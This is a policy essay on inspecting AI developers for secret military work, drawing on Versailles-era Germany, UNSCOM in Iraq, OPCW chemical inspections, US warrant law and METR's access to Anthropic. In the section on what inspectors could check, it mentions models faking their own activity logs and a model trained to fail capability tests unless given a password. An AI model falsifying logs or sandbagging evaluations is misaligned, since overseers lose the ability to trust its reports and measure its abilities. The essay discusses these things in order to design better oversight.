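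People who write safety reports are especially well placed to judge them. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. According to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He criticized the companies' culture and did not accuse OpenAI of building secret weapons. Still, officials who receive a developer's declaration should interview the people who drafted it, without their managers in the room.

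Legislators could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases that result from their tips. An employee who holds millions of dollars in a developer's shares has a strong reason to stay silent, and a similar reward might offset it.

Whistleblowing works much less well when the government is helping to keep the secret. In 1929 the German magazine *Die Weltbühne* revealed that the army was secretly building up an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. A court sentenced the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's author, Walter Kreiser, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. An American who works on a classified AI project can lawfully complain to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to Congress, but can go to prison for giving the same classified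 facts to a newspaper. The legal channels therefore have to include people the president does not control.

Automation threatens this check more directly than any secrecy law does. In Davidson's scenario, the company replaces all its employees before it builds its drones, so nobody is left to write to the AI Office. A law could require human staff at any site able to produce weapons quickly, and give inspectors the right to speak to them in private. Companies would complain about the cost, and a few loyal employees might lie, as the chief executive might. But inspectors could at least question someone outside the company's leadership who had seen inside the factory.

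## Inspecting disarmed states: Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991

Inspectors can search sites that a government leaves out of its declarations. The Allies sent inspectors into Germany after the First World War, and the United Nations sent them into Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In both countries they found a great deal that officials had concealed, and they got most of it destroyed. The inspectors in Germany were less successful at stopping the country from learning how to build its next weapons, and those in Iraq could not convince the American and British governments in 2003 that Iraq had no banned weapons left.

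### The limits and the right to look

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men in ten divisions and banned Germany from having tanks, armoured cars, poison gas, submarines or an air force. Germany also had to dissolve the General Staff, which planned its wars, and stop sending Germans abroad for military training. Tanner (1992) explains in *From Versailles to Baghdad* that companies could make arms only in factories the Allies had approved, so many other factories had to close or switch to civilian goods.

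The treaty articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* also required Germany to disclose to the commissions the location of its munitions depots and arms factories, the designs of its warships and the personnel of its air services. Inspectors could go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Germany paid almost 29 million gold marks for all this.

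The limits on Iraq were narrower than those on Germany. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, let Iraq keep its army but required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely sell oil until the Security Council was satisfied that it had met these terms.

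Resolution 687 dealt mainly with weapons that already existed. In October 1991, Resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring of civilian sites where Iraq could make new ones. Iraq called the plans unlawful and rejected them for two years. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, Iraq did not let UNSCOM survey places such as university laboratories and pesticide factories until late 1993.

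### What the inspectors found

Inspectors need a complete initial count of weapons, and they never got one in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles came into force in January 1920, nearly seven months after Germany signed it. By then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians, and Germany claimed to have destroyed others before anyone could check. In September 1922 the Allies were still asking for figures on what Germany had possessed at the armistice (Burns and Urquidi, *Disarmament in Perspective*, 1968).

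The Allied commissions in Germany were large. Tanner counts about 400 Allied officers and another 1,000 supporting staff, while a review of Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament after World War I* (2006) gives a peak of more than 1,200 people for the military commission alone. By Tanner's figures, inspectors made 33,381 visits in 39 and a half months, or about 28 a day. According to newspaper figures he quotes, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million shells and mines, and 13,383 aircraft by spring 1922.

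Nobody had defined "war material", so inspectors argued over dual-use goods case by case. General Morgan, a British member of the military commission, asked whether a field kitchen counted. His colleague General Bingham found that the machines for making sporting and military rifles were practically the same. Nitrogen compounds could be made into either fertiliser or gunpowder.

Some of the German liaison officers assigned to help the inspectors obstructed them. They put off questions by saying they had to consult a superior, or they failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks an excuse to refuse entry. The Allies responded by paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped to find, with a limit of 10,000 marks. Tanner repeats the commission's claim that it received 20 million denunciations, about one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe.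 But plenty of equipment was hidden, including 600 gun barrels that inspectors discovered in one factory in Saxony.

Iraq was just as uncooperative. Its first declaration, in April 1991, listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles. In June Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, which are machines that enrich uranium. In September inspectors spent four days in a car park because Iraq would not let them leave with documents on its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq relented after the Security Council threatened to act, according to the United Nations' chronology of the inspections.

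In March 1992 Iraq admitted to another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons. It said it had destroyed most of these the previous summer without telling the UN, a violation of Resolution 687. UNSCOM then supervised the destruction of what remained. By its own final count, it oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

### Weapons work abroad and in disguise

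The Allied inspectors' authority stopped at the German border, so the German army took its forbidden work abroad. In March 1922 it signed a preliminary contract for the aircraft company Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. German pilots later trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, and tank crews at a school near Kazan that the Germans called Kama. The German and Soviet armies also worked together on poison gas.

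To keep up with submarine technology, the German navy began subsidising a design office in The Hague in 1922. The office, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, sold its work to foreign navies. A boat built in Finland to one of its designs became the prototype for Germany's first new submarines. Germany commissioned the first of these in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines.

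Burns and Urquidi think it may have been legal to make forbidden weapons abroad through private firms, even with military subsidies. An AI developer could exploit the same gap. If a ban covered only work done inside one country, Larkfield could have a foreign subsidiary or an independent company abroad train its targeting model.

Inside Germany, the army disguised its General Staff by spreading the work across several departments. The inspectors discovered this in 1923–24. The defence ministry also bought haulage companies or made agreements with them to get round the limits on military vehicles. In 1931 the British military attaché saw troops training with a dummy anti-tank gun. The barrel was wooden, but the shield, sights and most of the carriage were real. He calculated that if the army had secretly made steel barrels, it could turn the dummies into working guns within hours.

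Historians disagree about how much the inspectors missed. Burns and Urquidi, drawing on research in captured German documents, conclude that no important evasion escaped notice while the commissions were at work, though they admit that treaty violators may not record what they do. But they also report that the Allies did not know about Germany's early arrangements with the Soviet Union and that the collaboration became public only in 1926, so their conclusion holds only if the collaboration was unimportant.

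Some think the disarmament of Germany after 1919 was effective. In 1931 the German army had 70 military aircraft and ten tanks, and in March 1933 it had enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. Ian Johnson, a historian who worked in 23 archives, disagrees in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* (2021). He found that almost every tank Germany had at the start of the Second World War was based on engineering done in the Soviet Union, and that seven of Germany's eight aircraft manufacturers had done research there.

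Both accounts can be right because they cover different things. The secret bases gave Germany few weapons in 1931, but they provided tested designs and trained officers, which helped Hitler expand the military quickly once he had money and factories. Inspectors could not have found these gains by counting weapons. The problem would be worse with an AI developer, whose main military asset might be a model that fits on a few disks.

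### Checking Iraq against other people's records

UNSCOM could not trust Iraq's declarations, so it looked for records that Iraq had not written. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scud missiles. Inspectors compared that number with Iraq's records of missiles it had fired or used in training, and with the remains of those it had destroyed, and eventually accounted for all but two. They called this comparison a material balance. The check on Larkfield's drones uses the same arithmetic. The IAEA also traced equipment through the foreign companies that had sold it to Iraq's nuclear programme.

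This method also exposed the biological programme. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. It claimed that the health ministry had ordered too much and sent it to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991.

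According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Iraq completely covered up its biological weapons programme until UNSCOM confronted it with evidence in early 1995. Resolution 707 had demanded "full, final and complete" disclosure in August 1991, and Iraq submitted five biological declarations that it described in those words. The table, based on the United Nations' chronology, shows how Iraq's account changed.

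| Date | Iraq's account of its biological programme | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | No programme | The ceasefire required a declaration |
| August 1991 | Research for "defensive military purposes" | The first biological inspectors arrived |
| May 1992 | A defensive programme only | Iraq had admitted hiding missiles and chemical weapons |
| July 1995 | An offensive programme, but no finished weapons | UNSCOM had presented its evidence |
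| August 1995 | A much larger programme, including finished weapons | Hussein Kamel had defected |
| September 1997 | A fifth full declaration | Iraq had blocked more inspections |

Outside experts unanimously judged the fifth declaration incomplete and technically flawed.

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run all of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Iraq then claimed that he had hidden information from the inspectors, and handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm. The documents led to further admissions about nuclear weapons development and the nerve agent VX. Taylor reports in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* that Iraq had made weapons from bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins, including some meant to destroy crops. UNSCOM acknowledged in a United Nations (1995) report that it had to revise some of its assessments.

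Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme five weeks before Kamel defected, although people often credit him with exposing it. His defection revealed how far the programme had gone, but it might have had much less effect if UNSCOM had not already known what to ask about.

The inspectors had also been inside the main biological weapons plant, Al-Hakam, in 1991. Iraq told them the plant made animal feed, and they had no proof otherwise. UNSCOM supervised its destruction in 1996, after Iraq's admissions. Access to a dual-use site has limited value if inspectors cannot tell what its owner uses it for, and the same would be true of a data centre.

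### When the enforcing governments disagreed

Inspectors could not force Germany or Iraq to comply. When the Germans refused to cooperate, the commissions in Germany had to ask the Allied governments for help, and those governments disagreed almost from the start. In April 1920 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, said he believed Germany sincerely wanted to fulfil the treaty, but the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought the Germans were lying. Britain therefore preferred to negotiate and give Germany more time, while France wanted to occupy more territory.

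In May 1921 the Allies jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany carried out most of its remaining obligations within months. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections all but ceased for nearly two years.

The Allies held a final general inspection from September 1924 to January 1925. Tanner reports that it found that Germany had complied with about 95% of the terms. France thought the other 5% was dangerous, and the Allies delayed their withdrawal from part of the Rhineland because of it. In June 1925 they sent Germany a list of 13 violations. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported the commission's charges that Germany had hidden surplus arms and was giving young people military training.

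By then the Allies wanted better relations with Germany more than full compliance. They signed the Locarno treaties with it that December, and it joined the League of Nations in 1926. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army had been making aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Days later, the Allies announced that the inspectors would leave on 31 January 1927. Tanner thinks the Allies had come to fear the violations less than an alliance between Germany and the Soviet Union, which punishing Germany might have made more likely.

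The League could still order an investigation by majority vote, but it never did. Britain refused to sign further protests, arguing that enforcement was now the League's responsibility. Hitler openly rejected the military limits in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936.

Iraq exploited similar divisions. In January 1993 it let UNSCOM's aircraft fly again after American, British and French air raids. By October 1997 the Security Council was so divided that France, Russia and China abstained from a resolution that merely threatened new sanctions. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, later blamed the divisions on bribes and oil deals that Saddam offered through a UN humanitarian programme. Musings on Iraq's *Charles Duelfer's Account Of The End Of The 1990s U.N. Inspections* (2009) objects that he says nothing about how much the inspectors had achieved. A large AI developer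 could create similar divisions by offering jobs, tax revenue or a model that the army wants.

Iraq used the time this gave it to remove and destroy documents. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a "sensitive" site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river. Iraq then declared presidential sites off limits and expelled the American inspectors. Bailey, who studied Iraq's methods of obstruction, adds that Iraq tore down buildings and left unexploded munitions in the inspectors' way.

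Keiger (2006), in *Limiting arms, enforcing limits*, compares the two cases and concludes that both sets of inspectors suffered badly from having no intelligence sources of their own. UNSCOM depended on member states for intelligence, and its surveillance plane was an American U-2. In early 1999 US newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government, which lent support to Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. Honest AI developers also have reason to fear inspection, because a government could use the inspectors to steal their models or learn about their other customers.

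UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began, and never returned. Keiger notes that neither inspection regime lasted much more than seven years.

### Proving that weapons are gone

Losing the inspectors hurt foreign governments' knowledge of Iraq far more than it had hurt their knowledge of Germany. Burns and Urquidi find that after 1927, ordinary military attachés and intelligence officers tracked German violations about as well as the inspectors had. Germany was an open country until 1933, and French officials could find evidence of violations in its newspapers and company catalogues. Iraq had no free press, so without inspectors, foreign governments had to rely on defectors, satellite images and the gaps in Iraq's old declarations.

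The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*, written in the late 1990s, cites evidence that Iraq had made at least 25 more chemical and biological warheads than it admitted and lied about where and when it destroyed others. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. The bombs left unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

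But a gap in the accounts doesn't prove that the weapons still exist. The missing bombs might have been in a bunker, or a clerk might have kept poor records during a long war. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes existed, though he did not rule it out.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found some empty chemical warheads and began destroying a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, but it found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 7 March 2003 that he had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

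A search that finds nothing should reassure officials less if they think the other side is good at hiding weapons. Suppose an official is 80% sure that weapons exist and thinks each round of inspections has an independent 50% chance of finding them if they do. After five rounds that find nothing, she should be only about 11% sure. If she thinks each round has just a 5% chance, she should still be 76% sure. Iraq's past lies were a good reason to assume a low chance of detection. The danger is that a sufficiently suspicious official can assume a chance so low that she dismisses any number of failed searches.

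The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no significant stocks left. It found no evidence of new biological weapons, though it believed Saddam had wanted to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended. An official US commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

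Kamel had told UN inspectors much the same in August 1995, when he said Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as a reason to distrust inspections, but did not mention that statement. Kamel could not be questioned again because Iraqi gunmen had killed him in 1996, soon after he returned to Iraq.

Iraq destroyed weapons in secret in 1991 to hide how much it possessed. With few records or witnesses, it later found it almost impossible to prove that the weapons were gone. Fear inside the government also kept information from the UN. Rihab Taha, a leading scientist in the biological programme, later told American investigators that her colleagues had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991, and that they dared not tell the UN because he might find out.

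An AI developer that secretly deleted a forbidden model would, like Iraq, struggle to prove that it no longer had it. Inspectors in Iraq could at least dig up warhead fragments and test them for chemicals, but deleting a file doesn't rule out copies stored elsewhere. A law that orders a developer to give up a military model should therefore require the developer to record every copy from the start and let inspectors watch the deletion.

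## Inspecting private companies, from chemical plants to AI data centres

Germany and Iraq admitted inspectors because they had lost wars. In peacetime, a company has to admit them only if the law requires it, and it has valuable trade secrets to protect. Chemical manufacturers have been subject to international inspections since 1997, under rules that protect most of their trade secrets. So far, AI developers have mainly given access to outside evaluators they invited.

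### Routine visits to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that civilian factories are not making them. A company reports its chemicals to its own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the British authority collects this information from about 350 organisations a year, which are also legally required to admit inspectors.

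The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them might be able to switch to more dangerous ones. The table shows the annual quantities at which a site's duties begin and the number of inspections, which is taken from OPCW (2025).

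| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 100 grams in a research or medical laboratory | The same | 11 |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ink | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 42 |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
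| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 137 |

The thresholds deliberately exempt some declared factories from routine inspection. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A factory that makes 150 tonnes of it a year has to declare it but is not routinely inspected.

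Even above the thresholds, visits are rare. About 5,000 sites worldwide are liable to inspection, so 200 visits a year means an average of one per site every 25 years, though inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants more often. In Britain, 66 organisations declared "other organic" production in 2025 and inspectors visited three sites. The treaty limits inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic plants in any one country to three a year plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026, and India (2025) has urged it to return to 241 in 2027.

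Inspectors also depend on governments to send them the list of sites. Of the 88 states that declared facilities or activities for 2023, only 68 did so on time, according to another report from the OPCW (2025).

During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the declaration and look for chemicals or equipment that should not be there. Sometimes they take samples, as they did at one British plant in 2025. A company gets two to five days' notice, but nerve agents and their ingredients leave traces that are hard to scrub out of pipes.

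The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* protects trade secrets at each stage. The host can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. The final report contains only facts relevant to compliance, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that these rules have the same legal force as the ban on chemical weapons. However, the OPCW accepts no liability if an inspector leaks information, which is a weakness from a company's point of view.

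Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to report only whether a sample contains a chemical relevant to the treaty, so they do not learn what else the company makes. AI regulators could copy this idea with a test that runs inside a developer's own data centre and shows whether a model has a forbidden ability, without giving them a copy of the model.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

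Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Once inspectors reach the site, they can watch the exits while they negotiate how much they may see inside.

By the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no government had requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW still trains its staff for them. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand to inspect its own factories in return. Defenders of the system say that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating. That argument is weaker now than it was in 1997, because a potential violator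 can see how reluctant governments have been to request one.

An AI law could avoid some of this by letting the inspectorate decide when to make a short-notice visit. It could also require a minimum number of such visits each year, so that a visit would not amount to a public accusation.

### Inspections that depended on consent

European governments had tried to inspect private arms makers four decades earlier. When West Germany joined the Western European Union, a defence alliance of seven states, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The alliance's Agency for the Control of Armaments, which began work in Paris in 1955, was supposed to check that West Germany kept this promise. It also checked the members' stocks of other weapons on the European mainland, and the treaty allowed it to inspect factories as well as depots.

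But the treaty bound governments and did not settle what rights a private factory owner had. An inspector might damage the business or reveal a manufacturing secret, and the owner would have struggled to sue an international agency. In December 1957 the members signed a further convention that would have required firms to admit inspectors and created a tribunal to hear the firms' complaints. France never ratified it, so it never came into force.

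The Agency therefore had to ask each private firm for permission several weeks in advance. Its annual reports recorded that no firm ever refused. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm with something to hide could agree and then remove it before the inspectors arrived. Governments also kept the Agency away from some of the most important weapons. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960, but the Agency never inspected the French arsenal.

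The inspectors had no power to insist on entry without the legal guarantees, though these looked like a concession to business. An AI inspection law would likewise need both a duty to admit inspectors and a court where a developer can claim compensation if inspectors leak its secrets.

### Warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look around Ferrol Barlow's electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Barlow refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with him in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

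The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get, though. The agency only has to show a judge that it chose the firm under a general, neutral plan, not that it suspects the firm of anything. A random draw from a list of declared data centres would probably qualify. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company beforehand, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

Inspectors need no warrant if the owner consents or there is an emergency. They can also look from outside. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court ruled that environmental officials could photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from an aeroplane without a warrant. Similar photographs of an AI developer's property could show new cooling equipment or rows of drones in a yard.

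Another exception covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners enter the business expecting inspections. The Court has put liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and scrapyards on this list. Federal agents can check a licensed gun maker's records and stock once a year without a warrant. A law allowing such inspections still has to limit when, where and what inspectors search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels and stressed how short the list was. AI developers are not on it. A licensing law for military AI might add the licensed work, but probably not a developer's whole business.

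Congress has already applied these rules to weapons inspections. Under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, if an American company refuses a routine inspection, the government needs the easier warrant. For a challenge inspection it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause that someone broke the law. A tip from an employee could supply the evidence. The same law lets the president refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. If Congress copied that clause for AI, a president could shield a developer that was secretly building weapons for him. The warrant requirement protects against the opposite abuse, because officials must persuade a judge before they can search a company that has annoyed the president.

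### What inspectors could check at an AI developer

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, considered a total ban on military AI unworkable but thought governments might be able to verify narrower limits. They suggested intrusive inspections, rules about features that outsiders can observe, such as a drone's size or payload, and restrictions on computing hardware. They also warned that a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may reveal its weaknesses too, which is an old difficulty in arms control.

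*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops the hardware idea into a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Officials would find AI chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would then monitor whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The plan relies on advanced AI chips being expensive and specialised, and on a leading model needing thousands of them.

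At Larkfield, inspectors could count the chips, read the electricity meter and ask what each block of chips had been doing. Unexplained hours of use would suggest a hidden project. But the treaty is meant to stop superintelligence, and this check is much weaker against weapons work. A cluster that performs 10²⁶ operations in a month reaches 10²⁴ in about seven hours and 10²² in about four minutes. Retraining an existing model to recognise targets could take fewer than 10²² operations, in which case it would need no approval. Once trained, a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is designing a warhead or a bridge.

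Training records reveal more about a model's purpose because they show what data it learned from and what behaviour the developer rewarded. Aerial footage with soldiers labelled as targets would be strong evidence of military work. To check that the records are genuine, inspectors could require Larkfield to save copies of the model at intervals during training. They would then pick one interval at random and repeat that part of the training on chips they trusted, using the declared data. If the result matched the next saved copy, apart from small numerical differences between machines, that part of the record would probably be true.

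This would not expose a training run that Larkfield never recorded. It would also reveal little about a general assistant, which learns about explosives and chemistry from the same books and websites. The records also have to be kept where the models cannot access them, given that OpenAI's models faked parts of their own activity logs in July 2026.

Customer contracts and usage logs are the most direct evidence of who uses a model and for what. They might show that an obscure company accounts for a tenth of Larkfield's drone-planning requests, or that Larkfield's own executives regularly ask about armour in the evenings. But a customer can split a weapons problem into harmless-looking questions or buy access through a reseller. A model that runs on the army's own network may leave the developer no logs, as happened with Claude Gov.

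These logs also contain the private conversations of millions of people. A government that could read them freely would have the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. Inspectors could start with totals for each large account and for the developer's internal use, and could be required to get a warrant before reading individual conversations.

Inspectors could test the models for skill at weapons design, hacking or controlling a swarm. A high score proves that a model has the skill, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Larkfield could train a model to fail such questions unless the user types a password. Inspectors could try to bring out a hidden skill by training a copy further on weapons problems, but for that they need much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. They would also have to confirm that they tested the model Larkfield actually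 uses, for example by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes computed from the model's file that change if the file does. Even a sound test would not show whether anyone had put the model to military use, since many civilian models would have some skill in chemistry and hacking.

Robot and drone factories suit traditional inspection best. Explosives, bomb-release mechanisms and firing ranges are hard to pass off as civilian, and inspectors can compare the number of motors bought with the number of drones sold. A law could also adopt Lamberth and Scharre's idea of limiting how much an unlicensed company's drones may carry. These measures would miss a fleet of ordinary delivery drones that needs only new software for military use, a factory that has not yet converted to military production, or a foreign contractor that makes the armed version.

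Inspectors would probably learn the most about military work from visiting factories and reading contracts, and the least from counting chips. Combining the checks gives stronger evidence. Three thousand surplus drones in a warehouse might be the result of bad planning, but that is harder to believe if Larkfield has also trained a model on footage of crowds.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

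METR has had closer access to a leading AI developer than most outsiders. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. METR measured how much AI had sped up the company's research, but an inspector looking for secret military models would need much of the same material.

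The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the information it got from Anthropic. This included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, spending on AI agents, internal documents on AI's contributions to research, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics.

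METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

Inside access changed the conclusion about the pace of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and had not released. As thezvi points out, someone who knew only of the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Inspectors who tested only the products Larkfield sells would similarly miss any model it kept for itself.

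METR could tell the public much less than it knew. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still say how much access it had been given, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. According to Infobae, METR admitted that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

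Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

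Redactions can be less damaging than this. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk earlier in the year, there were five redactions, each with a stated reason. METR (2026) judged that publishing those passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

METR also depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI developers, but they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Any company taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could have withdrawn partway through, which is the same problem the Western European Union had. METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic, saying that the public version of its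 August risk report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL.

In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff, part of a wider move to place evaluators inside companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Customer data presumably includes what the Pentagon or any other armed force does with a model, so the evaluators would not see it.

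OPCW inspectors keep secrets too, but their organisation can refer a violation to its member governments, and METR has no such authority behind it. Thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full November report. An inspection law could remove the need for a subpoena by requiring that the complete findings go to the regulator and a committee of the legislature, and a redacted version to the public. The committee matters because a regulator that answers only to the president could suppress a finding about a company he relied on.

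### The odds of finding a violation

Suppose AI developers have declared 40 sites, two of which hide a violation, and inspectors visit ten at random. They leave 30 sites unvisited. The chance that the first violator is among those 30 is 30/40, and the chance that the second is among the remaining 29 is then 29/39. Multiplied together, these give a 56% chance of missing both, so the chance of visiting at least one violator is:

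1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 44%

Inspectors may also visit a violator and notice nothing, as they did at Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1991. If they have a 50% chance of catching each violator they visit, they have a 75% chance of catching at least one when they visit both. They have a 38% chance of visiting exactly one violator and a 6% chance of visiting both, so the detection probability is 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.75, or about 24%.

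| Inspection effort | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 10 visits, 50% chance of recognising a violation | 24% |
| 10 visits, 90% chance of recognising a violation | 40% |
| 20 visits, 50% chance of recognising a violation | 44% |
| 10 visits a year for five years, 50% chance each time | 74% |
| 10 visits guided by tips that lead to both violators, 50% chance each time | 75% |

Training inspectors better would therefore help almost as much as doubling the number of visits. The five-year figure assumes that sites are drawn at random each year and that inspectors are no more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make a new one. Five years is also probably too long to wait if AI speeds up weapons research as much as Forethought expects. With good tips, inspectors achieve about the same result in one year.

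The OPCW would be much less likely to catch violators if it chose sites purely at random. If two of 5,000 sites were in violation, and inspectors visited 200 a year with a 50% chance of recognising a violation when they visited one, they would have about a 4% chance each year of catching at least one violator. That risk might still deter an ordinary chemical company, which has a lot to lose and little to gain from making nerve gas, but it would hardly deter an executive who expected to control the country before anyone noticed.

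False alarms would be common as well. If inspectors wrongly suspect 5% of the honest sites they visit, ten visits will produce about 0.5 false alarms on average and only 0.25 correct ones, so most suspicions would fall on innocent developers. An inspectorate would need to take a second, closer look before punishing anyone, and a government that wanted to harass a company would have many suspicions to use as pretexts.

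All these numbers assume that violators keep their forbidden work at a declared site. Random visits to declared sites cannot find an undeclared one, however many visits inspectors make. If there is an even chance that the violators have moved everything to undeclared sites, the 24% falls to 12%. Moving is also easier for an AI developer than for a chemical company. With five days' notice, a developer could copy a model to another country and delete the original, while a chemical company would not have time to clean a nerve-gas plant thoroughly.

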